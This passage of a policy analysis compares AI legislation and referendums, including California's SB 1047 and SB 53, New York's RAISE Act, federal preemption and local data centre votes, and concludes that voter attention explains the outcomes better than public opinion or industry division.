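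No state has yet held a popular vote on how powerful an AI model may become. In January 2026 OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media merged two rival Californian ballot proposals, but both concerned protecting children who use chatbots. As OpenAI's involvement shows, companies can write initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a Californian law that would have made many of them employees. It passed with 59% of the vote, and the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority. A Californian initiative could therefore make an exemption from an AI limit as hard to repeal as a limit passed the same way.

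### Why some measures passed

| Measure | Public opinion | Position of companies | Attention from voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Mostly in favour | Most opposed, Anthropic mildly in favour | Low | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Rules on AI safety popular | Anthropic in favour, others wanted changes | Low | Passed without audits |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | In favour | Most opposed | Low | Passed without its ban on release |
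| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Against | Most in favour, Anthropic opposed | Moderate | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Wanted careful management | Many European firms wanted a delay | Low | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Local data centre measures, November 2026 | 77% of votes against data centres | Developers opposed the limits | High | Limits won 40 of 41 |

Public support explains these outcomes less well than the other factors. It was high for both SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which passed, and New York's legislators gave up the strongest clause of the most popular bill. Public support seems to have persuaded politicians to pass something, because the governor who vetoed SB 1047 then had a reason to sign SB 53, but it did not determine what the laws contained.

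Division within the industry explains more, but its influence is easy to overstate. Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53, and its money gave supporters of regulation a way to counter Leading the Future. But Anthropic also came to view SB 1047 favorably, and Newsom still vetoed it. A company may also endorse a law partly because compromise has made it mild. Both state laws that governors signed in 2025 require what careful developers were already doing, and they would probably have passed even if Anthropic had stayed neutral.

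Salience best explains the cases in which companies lost something they wanted. Residents who could see a building site and an electricity bill beat developers almost everywhere they managed to hold a vote. This fits Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which business gets its way on issues that few voters follow. The main exception is the Senate's vote on preemption, which was mostly due to organised state officials. Researchers can't use the data centre votes alone to separate the effect of salience from that of direct voting, because people cared most in the towns that held a vote. They would need to compare these towns with ones that were just as angry but had no referendum, and could study Independence and Marana for that purpose.

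It is too early to tell whether any of these rules will last. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect, and most of the data centre measures are a month old. If SB 53 survives, it will be the first of the state laws to outlast the governor who signed it, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Even if the law stays on the books, his successor will be able to decide how much effort to put into enforcing it.
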